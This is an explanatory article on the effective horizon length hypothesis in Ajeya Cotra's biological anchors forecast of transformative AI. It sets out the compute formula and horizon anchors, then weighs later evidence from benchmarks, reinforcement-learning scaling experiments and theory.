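# The effective horizon length hypothesis in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

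## What effective horizon length is and how it sets the compute estimate

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience that a machine-learning model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model has improved or worsened its performance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the quantity in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. By transformative AI she meant AI able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, say from 3% a year to 30%. Effective horizon length (H for short) was the input she was least sure of. She thought any value from one second to several years plausible, and in her model the compute for training rises in direct proportion to it. So she made three estimates, for short, medium and long horizons, and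 the highest is about seven orders of magnitude above the lowest. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

Cotra put the report out for comment and never officially published it. In the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still in flux and that the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. The comments on the post include an objection to the definition of H and a detailed summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah.

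### Why the estimate starts from the brain

Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run. Epoch AI, a research group that published a visual guide to the report, explains that if compute is a key bottleneck, asking how much is needed is a concrete substitute for the vaguer question of when transformative AI will come.

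Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra guessed how large one would have to be from the human brain, the only working example of a system with the right range of abilities. Her central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she set the model's figure ten times higher, at 10¹⁶. This adjustment is a judgement call, and Shah lists the considerations behind it. An analysis by the researcher Paul Christiano had found that machines tend to be two or three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in energy use. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, used about as much computation as a bee's brain and seemed roughly as sophisticated as a bee. However, the model would not need every skill that the ancestral environment demanded of humans, which Cotra thought lowered the requirement by about one order of magnitude.

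All of this concerns the compute needed to run the model. Training takes vastly more, because the model must process a great deal of experience to learn, and H partly determines how much.

Cotra then estimates the date by comparing the compute requirement with what someone could afford. According to Shah's summary, she assumed that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, that a dollar buys twice as much compute every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles about every two years after reaching $1 billion in 2025. The median year in which someone can afford the run is 2052. At those rates, a thousandfold increase in H, which nobody had measured, delays the date by roughly eight years while all three trends continue, and by about twelve once spending has stopped growing quickly.

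### The definition

Training a neural network means making many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. An adjustment is only worth keeping if there is evidence that it helps. The effective horizon length, H, is how much experience the model must work through to get that evidence. H is short for fast tasks, where the evidence is available almost at once, and long for slow ones.

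Cotra measures effective horizon length in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of experience a human would take one second to process, which is about three or four words of text. The unit doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or about 3,000 years of human reading.

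*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later research note from Epoch AI, compares two tasks. Someone balancing a pole on one hand sees the result of each movement in less than a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years to find out whether a decision was right. The note puts the difference between these delays at up to eight orders of magnitude.

Sparse feedback, noisy feedback, and important inputs that rarely come up can also lengthen H, as delay does. A game scored only at the end gives one piece of feedback per match. If the people rating a model's answers disagree with each other, it takes many ratings to see that one version is slightly better. Chance also adds noise. A good decision can turn out badly, so it takes many decisions to tell skill from luck. A change that improves how a model handles emergencies will look worthless until one occurs, and the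 model may process a lot of experience before then.

The words "on average" in the definition matter too, because most tasks mix fast and slow skills. Cotra illustrates this with an artificial case. An agent must learn to control a complicated body well enough to move at all, and must also learn to keep moving left, which earns a reward only after 10,000 timesteps. Moving is hard to learn but gives feedback at every step. "Keep going left" gives feedback very slowly, but it is so simple that a few examples are enough. If the first skill takes N examples and the second takes M, the effective horizon of the whole problem is something like

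(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

That is barely more than 1 if one example in a million is slow, and about 101 if one in a hundred is. Cotra was unsure how closely real training runs resemble this, because it is hard to say what share of a network's capacity goes to any one skill.

H is therefore distinct from the length of a task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, yet OpenAI's Dota system learned to play strongly with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, largely because its fast combat play made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra also gives the example of a model that answers customer-service calls. The length of a call, a few minutes, is a cautious upper limit on H, but she expected the true figure to be well below that. Much of the model's training would teach it to produce sensible English, where nearly every word brings feedback, and a good reply usually depends on what the customer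 has just said.

The gap can also arise because the model does not have to run the whole time. If it acts for an hour and the consequences take a year to play out, the trainer has to simulate the year, but the model processes only the hour. Cotra expected running the model to take most of the compute.

H depends on how a model is trained as well as on the task. Cotra notes that researchers could take an ordinary short-horizon task, such as writing code, and let the model work for several subjective years before an overseer commented on the result. This would make the horizon enormously longer even though the task was the same.

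The definition is more technical for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for the outcomes of its actions. Trainers usually discount later rewards, so a reward one step away counts for a fraction γ of an immediate one, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. In Shah's summary, the effective horizon is the smaller of the episode's actual length and 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, it cannot exceed 100 steps, however long the episode is.

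### The formula

Cotra's estimate of training compute is a single product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second of experience. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. P is the number of parameters. The model needs K × P^α data points, where K and α are constants estimated from learning theory and past training runs.

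F is estimated from the brain, as above, at about 10¹⁶. To derive P from F, Cotra used the ratio between computation and parameters in existing networks. Typical designs perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She expected a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs every second, in line with human reading speeds and reaction times. Together, these ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value is about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

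The exponent α had weaker support. According to Shah's summary, many theoretical results suggest that data should grow in proportion to parameters (α = 1), while the experiments available in 2020 gave values from 0.37 to 1.39, depending on the study and the measure. Cotra chose 0.8, with wide uncertainty, and the matching value of K is about 1,700.

In this formula, a larger model takes more compute to train because each subjective second requires more compute and the model needs more data points. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the training compute by about 63. H enters to the first power, so doubling it only doubles the training compute. The horizon length hypothesis, which is disputed, is that training compute for a model of a given size rises in proportion to effective horizon length.

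Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She sets H at one subjective hour, since people need hours of play to get good at a new game. She guesses that the model must be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula then gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The printed calculation uses 10¹¹ as the parameter count, but only 3 billion gives the stated result.) Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such an unprofitable skill.

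For the transformative model, K × P^α is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every subjective second of horizon, which leaves H as the only value still to be chosen.

### Three ranges for H

Cotra divided the plausible horizon lengths into three ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and treated every tenfold step within a range as equally likely. She called the division somewhat arbitrary. The short range starts near the shortest horizons of problems that researchers were already solving in 2020. The long range extends past the time an early human took to grow up and have children, which matters because her case for long horizons is based on how evolution selected for the ability to learn.

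| Anchor | Range of H, in subjective seconds | Median H | F × H × K × P^α with central values | Median that Cotra reports | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

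In more familiar units, the boundaries are about 17 minutes, 1.7 weeks and 32 years. The report gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, which must be a slip. With that figure, the long range would overlap the medium one and span four and a half orders of magnitude, and its median would be about nine weeks rather than the year Cotra gives. A lower end of 1.7 weeks fits both the stated span and the stated median, and Shah's summary gives the same figure.

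The simple product exceeds the medians in the report by a factor of about twenty for the short anchor, seven for the medium one and two for the long one. It also puts the anchors exactly three orders of magnitude apart, six in all, whereas the reported medians span seven. Shah found a similar mismatch. Using medians, with a lower figure of about 10¹³ data points, he got H × 10²⁹ FLOP, while Cotra's own distributions were centred nearer H × 10³⁰. He suspected that the difference arose because she had multiplied whole probability distributions together. That is a reasonable guess, since the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians when the distributions are skewed or depend on one another, as F and P do here. Even a factor of twenty is small compared with the uncertainty about H.

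The weights are Cotra's probabilities that the minimum compute for a transformative model lies roughly where a given anchor puts it. Some later summaries print other figures, but those in the table are from the report. They add up to 65%, and the other 35% goes to possibilities outside the three neural network anchors:

- The genome anchor (10%) gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but keeps a horizon of 1 to 32 years, for a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP.
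- The lifetime anchor (5%) starts from the computation that a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds roughly three orders of magnitude because machines learn less efficiently than children.
- The evolution anchor (10%) takes the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- The last 10% covers the chance that the true requirement exceeds what any of the anchors predicts, in which case Cotra assumes no transformative AI this century.

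Since the genome anchor also contains H, three quarters of the total weight rests on estimates in which horizon length is a factor.

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low amounts of compute. If an amount that companies could already afford were enough, she reasoned, somebody would probably have built a transformative model, or at least something hugely profitable. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, and gave less probability to values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor and 10% in the short-horizon anchor, and barely changed the others.

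### An objection about units

One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* could not reconcile the definition of effective horizon length (H) with the formula. The definition concerns how much data a model must process, so H should be an amount of information, but Cotra states it in subjective seconds, and the formula requires subjective seconds per data point. The commenter granted that one could convert data to seconds by timing how long a brain takes to process it, but called this a leap of faith. The commenter also questioned why the definition involves small changes to the model. The formula seems to need the length of experience from which a model could extract as much as a human gets from one data point, which looks like a different quantity. Cotra answered many of the comments in the thread, but not this one.

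Part of the objection is easy to answer, because a subjective second is defined as an amount of experience. For text, converting words to subjective seconds is only a change of units, at three or four words per second. The conversion is less reliable for tasks that have no natural human pace.

"Per data point" is harder to defend, because Cotra relied mostly on language models for K and α, and a language model gets feedback on every token. Using the same constants for a slow task assumes that a whole horizon of experience, perhaps a year, teaches the model about as much as a single token teaches a language model. Shah states this assumption in his summary, where each run over the effective horizon counts as one piece of meaningful feedback and so as one data point. He adds that estimating the scaling law from reinforcement learning runs of the time could change the result by about one order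 of magnitude. That is somewhat reassuring for short horizons, but much less so for the long anchor, because nobody in 2020 had trained a model with a horizon anywhere near a year.

The definition also doesn't specify how small the change to the model is or how confident one must be about its effect. Both affect H, since a tiny improvement takes far more experience to detect than a large one. H is less ambiguous as a ratio of how much experience a slow task takes to how much next-word prediction takes, with the size of the change and the level of confidence held fixed. The formula can use this ratio, provided that K comes from next-word prediction.

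## Whether a transformative task needs a long horizon

Cotra expected short-horizon models to be useful. She guessed that techniques close to those of 2020 could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable human work, including customer service, routine coding, scheduling and repetitive factory work. Her case for long horizons rests on her view that a transformative model would also need to learn new things quickly.

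### The argument from evolution

In Cotra's view, a single model could speed up growth tenfold in two ways. It could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require picking up new skills at work about as efficiently as the people it replaced. Or it could speed up research into some other powerful technology, which would require navigating a complex field with little help, because human researchers could not keep pace. Either way, the model would have to learn efficiently about things its training data did not fully cover.

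Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, learns inefficiently. It applies the same simple correction rule to every data point. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, whereas AlphaStar played for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's Dota system for 7,000. Cotra suggests that people do better because they can reason about what a particular piece of information implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without dramatically reducing the data it needs, so she thought they were unlikely to write an algorithm by hand that learns as efficiently as a person.

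She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which the crude algorithm searches for a model that has its own, better way of learning. The trainer would reward the model for how well it plays a game it has never seen after some time with it, rather than for playing one particular game well. Each data point is then a whole attempt to learn something, so meta-learning lengthens H.

Cotra used evolution to estimate how long the horizon might be. Mice, crows and dogs all learn tricks that their ancestors never needed, and dogs learn some of them over months. She inferred that natural selection had acted on the ability to learn for hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. If it took evolution about a generation to distinguish the better learner of two similar brains, comparing two similar models in training might take as long. She called this a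 "naive" default.

The step from generations to H is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection acts only through survival and reproduction, so its feedback on learning ability takes a lifetime and is noisy, since a fast learner may still starve. A trainer can score learning directly, by giving the model an hour with a new game, measuring how well it plays, and moving on to the next game. H would then be about as long as it takes to learn the skill. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra says her earlier best guess was that, without clever tricks, H for meta-learning would be roughly the time a human needs to learn the average skill in the training set. That means hours for a video game, and years only for something like a profession.

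A training run with a horizon of years would also be awkward to carry out. Cotra pictured a population of agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. For training to finish in a reasonable time, the model would probably have to process thousands of inputs per second, far faster than a person, so humans could give feedback on only a tiny part of its experience.

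### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra used the video game example to check this argument. In 2020 she knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning, by its own internal process, something that takes a person more than a few minutes to learn. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but a person would see such patterns at once. She estimated that the video game model would cost $200 million with H at one hour, which would explain why nobody had built one. She also used the absence of such a model as evidence against the genome anchor. If the model needed only about one data point for each byte of the genome, the same skill would have cost between $2 million and $3 million, and somebody would probably have paid for it.

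The missing result is only weak support for long horizons because it has many possible explanations. Cotra acknowledged that the models may have been too small. In 2022 Cotra said it would be evidence of efficient meta-learning if a model trained on a number of games could then play a new one decently after a few hours of experience.

Something close to this happened in March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, launched a benchmark of unfamiliar games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and tested the games to make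 sure people could solve them all. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored poorly at first, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed much of the low score to memory problems. The score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress older parts of the session. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter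 that also preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the higher September score to the test software. This matters less for Cotra's question than it might seem, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The gap suggests that much of the learning happens in the model's working text. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This is much like the internal learning process Cotra predicted, and it is far more efficient than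 gradient descent.

Another worry is that labs train on imitations of a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the series' earlier puzzles, where Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its score is weaker evidence of general intelligence. Astra's performance would still show meta-learning in Cotra's sense, provided the test games were new.

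The larger limitation is that the games are short. People finish most of them in a few minutes and all of them in about 20, whereas Cotra had an hour in mind for the video game, and her long range for H starts at 1.7 weeks. The score also counts only actions, so a model isn't penalized for thinking longer between moves. Astra's result is good evidence that a model can match people at learning things that take minutes, and that training for this doesn't require episodes lasting a generation, but it isn't much evidence about skills that take people months to learn.

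### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra gave several reasons why H might be much shorter than the evolutionary argument suggests. Two, already discussed, are that the model need not run while the consequences of its actions play out and that some long-range skills are simple enough to need few examples. Most of the others involve getting feedback sooner.

The most direct way to get earlier feedback on a long task is to copy people or ask them. A model that imitates an expert gets feedback on every word, even where the expert was planning years ahead. Pretraining on human text is imitation on an enormous scale. Overseers can also reward actions that they expect to pay off later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. If recognising a good action takes a smaller model than choosing one, a modest number of human ratings can train a small model to judge actions, and that model can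 then score the large one many more times. These proxies for long-term value are only as good as the people who supply them, so they help less with skills that nobody has yet.

Another option is to build long decisions out of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of small inferences. Cotra suggested that researchers could train a model to make such inferences, chain many of them together, and then train the model to produce the final answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and training on the results. Today's reasoning models also work through long chains of short steps before they answer, which improves their performance substantially. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, language models without such reasoning still did poorly even on the first ARC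 benchmark, whose puzzles take people about 30 seconds.

Cotra also thought that some skills would carry over from short problems to long ones by themselves. For a model that practises addition on numbers of increasing length, the easiest way to do well may be to learn the actual rules, which work at any length. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea by chaining school-level word problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next. A 3-billion-parameter model practised on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, and earned a reward only if the final answer was right. The researchers then tested it on chains of up to eight. Other models got the same amount of training on single problems only, on chains of five only, or on a random mix of lengths.

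| Accuracy on chains of | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | Random mix | Gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 problems | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 12.7% | 58.5% |
| 5 problems | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 6 problems | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 8 problems | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

Some of the skill carried over to lengths the model never practised and to different material. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, and on propositional logic from 22.9% to 47.1%, though it fell slightly on geometry. But the model still failed more than 96% of the six-problem chains, and even the longest chains were short compared with anything in Cotra's medium range.

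The ability to solve single problems was also not enough for solving chains of them. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that longer problems require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which practice on single problems does not teach. They explain that training only on long chains failed because a model that almost never gets the final answer right almost never receives a reward. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the chains are lengthened gradually, it grows only in proportion to length, provided that the model keeps its earlier skills.

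Cotra's remaining reason is that some valuable work has a fairly short horizon anyway. A venture capitalist may spend years on a relationship with one company, but much of the job is a series of separate decisions about whether to invest. Software is similar. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that when results are easy to check, AI systems can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those they can handle in the test suite of METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI can complete. The author had expected a factor of about four. One commenter objected that such work may divide into parts that people could do separately, so that its real horizon is days or a week rather than months or a year. Either explanation supports the case for short horizons, because a project that takes months may never require the model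 to learn from feedback that takes months to arrive.

### Three views of mixed training

Real training combines many horizons, and Cotra described three views of how they average out. The first is that short-horizon training dominates, because predicting the next word or image teaches a model nearly all the concepts it needs. On this view, a little extra training adapts those concepts to longer tasks, so H stays near the bottom of the range.

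On the second view, some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must consist of long tasks, especially months or years spent learning something complex. Those long tasks then largely determine H. If 1% of data points last a year, H is at least 3.7 days, however short the others are. This view appealed most to Cotra when she began her investigation.

In the third view, there are fewer data points for longer tasks. Cotra uses ten scales, from 1 second to 1 billion seconds (32 years), each ten times longer than the one before. A share q of the data points goes to the shortest scale, the same share of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, and the last scale gets the rest. A high q means that a model can learn most of what long tasks require from short ones. Cotra calculated H for q = 0.8 and q = 0.2, and the other rows below use the same method.

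| q | Share of data points at the longest scale | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 in a trillion | 2 seconds |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 25 days |
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years |

H is so sensitive to q because each step up the scale makes data points ten times longer but multiplies their number by 1 − q. Long tasks therefore dominate the average unless q is at least 0.9. Even when q is 0.8, the one data point in 2 million that lasts 32 years contributes more than half of H.

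H also depends on the length of the longest task the model must practise. If that task takes a million seconds (1.7 weeks), H falls to about two minutes for q = 0.8 and three days for q = 0.2. So someone who expects poor transfer from short tasks to long ones can still expect a moderate H, as long as no training task has to last for years.

Progress since 2020 fits the first view best, with some qualifications. Developers have relied heavily on next-word prediction, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The resulting models can learn new games from the text they are given, but those games take only minutes. The h1 experiment looks more like the third view, since the skill transferred to slightly longer chains but faded quickly. Motwani and colleagues also tried training the model on fewer long chains and more short ones. When the shift was mild, the model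 did about as well as with equal numbers, but it had to process more text in total. Training can therefore work with fewer long examples without needing proportionally less compute.

### How Cotra changed her mind

By 2022 Cotra had moved towards short horizons because she had changed her mind about the first premise, that a transformative model must learn as efficiently as a person. She had seen little evidence that meta-learning takes little compute.

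In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because AI progress would then speed up many times over and the better systems that followed could automate the rest of science. She also thought this work was unusually well suited to short-horizon training. There is a lot of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is never written down. She still expected efficient learning to come, but probably after less efficient coding models had greatly accelerated AI research.

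Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the new possibility that a transformative model needs about as much compute as a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. H would then be about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her original short-horizon anchor. Her previous median for H across all the possibilities was several subjective hours. Along with other changes, the revision raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises forecasts of METR's time horizon, which is a different quantity from H.

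The new argument depends on how much of AI progress comes from research labour. If experiments are limited mainly by the supply of computer chips, automating the researchers speeds up progress less than Cotra supposed, and the first transformative model may have to do more than write code. A commenter on the Redwood Research post agrees that AI could have large effects with fairly short horizons, perhaps even today's, but expects such systems to be weaker at learning on the job and mostly limited to work that resembles their training. Developers would then have to prepare training for each new kind of work, and the efficient learner that Cotra first had in mind could arrive well after AI had begun to transform the economy.

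## Whether training compute grows in proportion to horizon length

Cotra gave a brief reason for making training compute proportional to effective horizon length (H). If it takes twice as much data to tell whether a change to the model helped, and training consists of many such changes, the whole run should take about twice as much data.

A commenter on Cotra's announcement post asked where the assumption of linear growth came from. The commenter had expected a stranger relationship between horizon length (H) and data, and suggested spreading probability over several forms, including logarithmic and exponential ones. The choice of form matters because H rises by a factor of a million between the medians of the short and long anchors. Over that range, compute would rise a thousandfold if it grew with the square root of H, and a trillionfold if it grew with the square.

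Cotra agreed that this uncertainty mattered a lot. She said it had implicitly led her to put more weight on the short-horizon anchor and on the chance that the true requirement exceeds every anchor. She still predicted linear scaling in clean artificial cases. For example, she expected training compute to double if someone inserted a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game or StarCraft.

That prediction is hard to doubt, since the model would process twice as many frames to get the same information. But blank frames contain no feedback or decisions, while a real task that takes twice as long usually involves more decisions. Some of these bring feedback along the way, and others make it harder to tell which decision caused the result.

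The definition of H also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Delay, noise and sparse feedback all count towards H, so if a task that lasts twice as long needs four times the data, a defender can reply that its H must be four times as long. For forecasting, the hypothesis is only useful if people can guess H from something they can observe, such as the length of the task or the delay before a reward. (Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" for a different quantity, roughly how many moves a planner must look ahead to choose well if it assumes random play after that.)

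### Reading digits with a longer horizon

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested the effect of horizon length directly. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train networks to read handwritten digits. At each timestep, the network sees a random digit, names it, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The network's answers don't affect which digits it sees later, so the natural horizon is a single step.

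Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon artificially by having the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier answers as well as to the one that earned it. The discount rate γ determined how far back the credit went. They set γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and varied the horizon length h from 1 to 256. When h is 1, γ is 0 and only the latest answer gets credit. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, and the algorithm spreads each reward over hundreds of answers that had nothing to do with it. They then counted how many digits networks of different sizes had to see before getting 99% of them right. The largest networks had 512 times as many parameters as the smallest.

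They expected a particular pattern. The algorithm estimates from a batch of examples how to adjust the parameters, and this estimate (the gradient) is noisy. Its variance has two parts. One comes from the task and doesn't depend on h. The other comes from crediting the wrong answers, and it is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, which is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in step with h after that. A batch twice as large compensates for twice the variance. The number of samples needed should therefore be about

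a + b × h,

where a and b depend on the network and on the target accuracy.

The measurements fit this closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number of samples fell as h rose. Hilton and colleagues suspected that their training settings caused this.

Because a is fixed, the number of samples can grow much more slowly than the horizon. Suppose that a is 100 and b is 1. The network then needs 101 samples when h is 1 and 356 when h is 256, so a 256-fold longer horizon requires only 3.5 times as many samples. Another 256-fold increase in h, to 65,536, multiplies the number of samples by 184, and a third multiplies it by almost 256, because b × h is by then so much larger than a that growth is nearly proportional.

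However, the constant of proportionality is lower than a measurement at h = 1 would suggest. Someone who measured the number of samples needed at h = 1 and multiplied by the horizon would predict 101 samples per unit of h, when the true figure approaches 1 as h grows. With these invented numbers, the prediction ends up about 100 times too high, and lengthening the horizon further doesn't reduce the error. Cotra's estimate is open to the same error, because its constants come mostly from language models. No one knows how large the error might be for a transformative model.

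The digit task also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. An early mistake never spoils later work, rewards are never sparse, and the network doesn't have to explore to find a strategy that works. The long horizon only makes training harder, and the trainers could have removed it by setting γ to 0. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

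They also trained networks on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. A longer horizon could explain much of this gap, but the two tasks differ in so many other ways that the figure can't be used to measure H. The exponent that relates the best model size to compute was similar in the two tasks, which mildly supports Cotra's use of the same exponent at every horizon. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, still relies on the finding that horizon changes the multiplier but not the exponent.

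Hilton and colleagues suspect that horizon length changes even within one training run. An agent may first learn skills that get quick feedback and then those with slower feedback, so the relevant delay grows as the agent improves. A single H for the whole run would then be an average, as in Cotra's definition, but its value would depend on how good the final model has to be.

When asked whether the results implied more or less compute in Cotra's framework, Hilton replied that it depended on what one had expected. The fixed part lowers the requirement compared with strict proportionality, but sparse rewards, which the experiment ignored, could raise it again. He also thought the results gave some support to the neural network anchors in general, and that trusting those anchors more could move a forecast in either direction.

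### Counting episodes and counting timesteps

One theorem seems at first to contradict Cotra. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that faces a fixed number of possible situations and actions, in episodes whose total reward cannot exceed 1. It proves that the number of episodes needed has to grow only with powers of the logarithm of their length, whereas other researchers had conjectured that it must grow at least in proportion to the length. The algorithm uses what the learner observed while following one strategy to help simulate how another would have done. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) adds that the best known lower bound for such problems is the same as for problems with a single step, so even the logarithm may be unnecessary.

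But a model has to process every timestep. If episodes become ten times longer and the learner still needs about the same number of them, it processes about ten times as many timesteps. Cotra's formula likewise uses a fixed number of data points, each lasting H. The theorem therefore supports compute growing in proportion to horizon length, as long as the number of possible situations stays the same. That is a strong condition, because longer tasks usually lead to situations that never come up in short ones, and the number of episodes in the bound rises with about the fifth power of the number of situations.

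In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reaches much the same relationship by counting information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however long the episode was, while in next-word prediction every token carries up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before its answer is graded gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. If a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn, the compute needed to learn it grows in proportion to episode length.

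Ord's figures also lend some support to the assumption that a slow learner learns about as much from a whole horizon of experience as a language model learns from one token. One bit per horizon is not much less than three bits per token, at least compared with the uncertainty about H. But a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit on average, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to about 0.08 bits.

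Ord gives several reasons for caution. A grader who awards partial credit can convey more than one bit. Models don't necessarily learn all the information available to them, and some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning has also worked much better than one would expect from the raw numbers. Ord guesses that it teaches narrow skills in depth and adds little breadth. Another possibility is that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge a task requires and needs only a few more bits to use it well.

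### When early steps are hard to judge

Compute could grow much faster than horizon length if the result of a long episode reveals very little about the steps that led to it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses a chain of steps in which the learner sees only whether the final outcome was a success. Each step preserves at most a fraction η of the evidence about whether an earlier step was good or bad. Judging a step that comes d steps before the end therefore requires a number of outcomes at least proportional to (1/η)^d. If η is 0.9, every 22 extra steps multiply this minimum by about ten. In one of Emadi's examples, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 from the end if η is 0.9, but only up to about 32 if η is 0.7.

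The exponential growth depends on the assumption that every step weakens the evidence the outcome gives about earlier steps. A bug in a program can stay unchanged until a test exposes it, in which case η is 1 and the evidence does not decay. When the outcome does reveal little about an early step, the step usually made little difference to the chance of success, so the learner loses little by misjudging it, though the losses from many such steps could still add up. Checking the work along the way restores the evidence, but the number of checks has to rise almost in proportion to the length of the chain to avoid exponential growth.

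Training compute can also grow exponentially with horizon length, because success becomes rarer on longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 10-step chain about one time in nine and a 50-step chain about one time in 70,000. Motwani and colleagues lengthened their chains of problems gradually for this reason.

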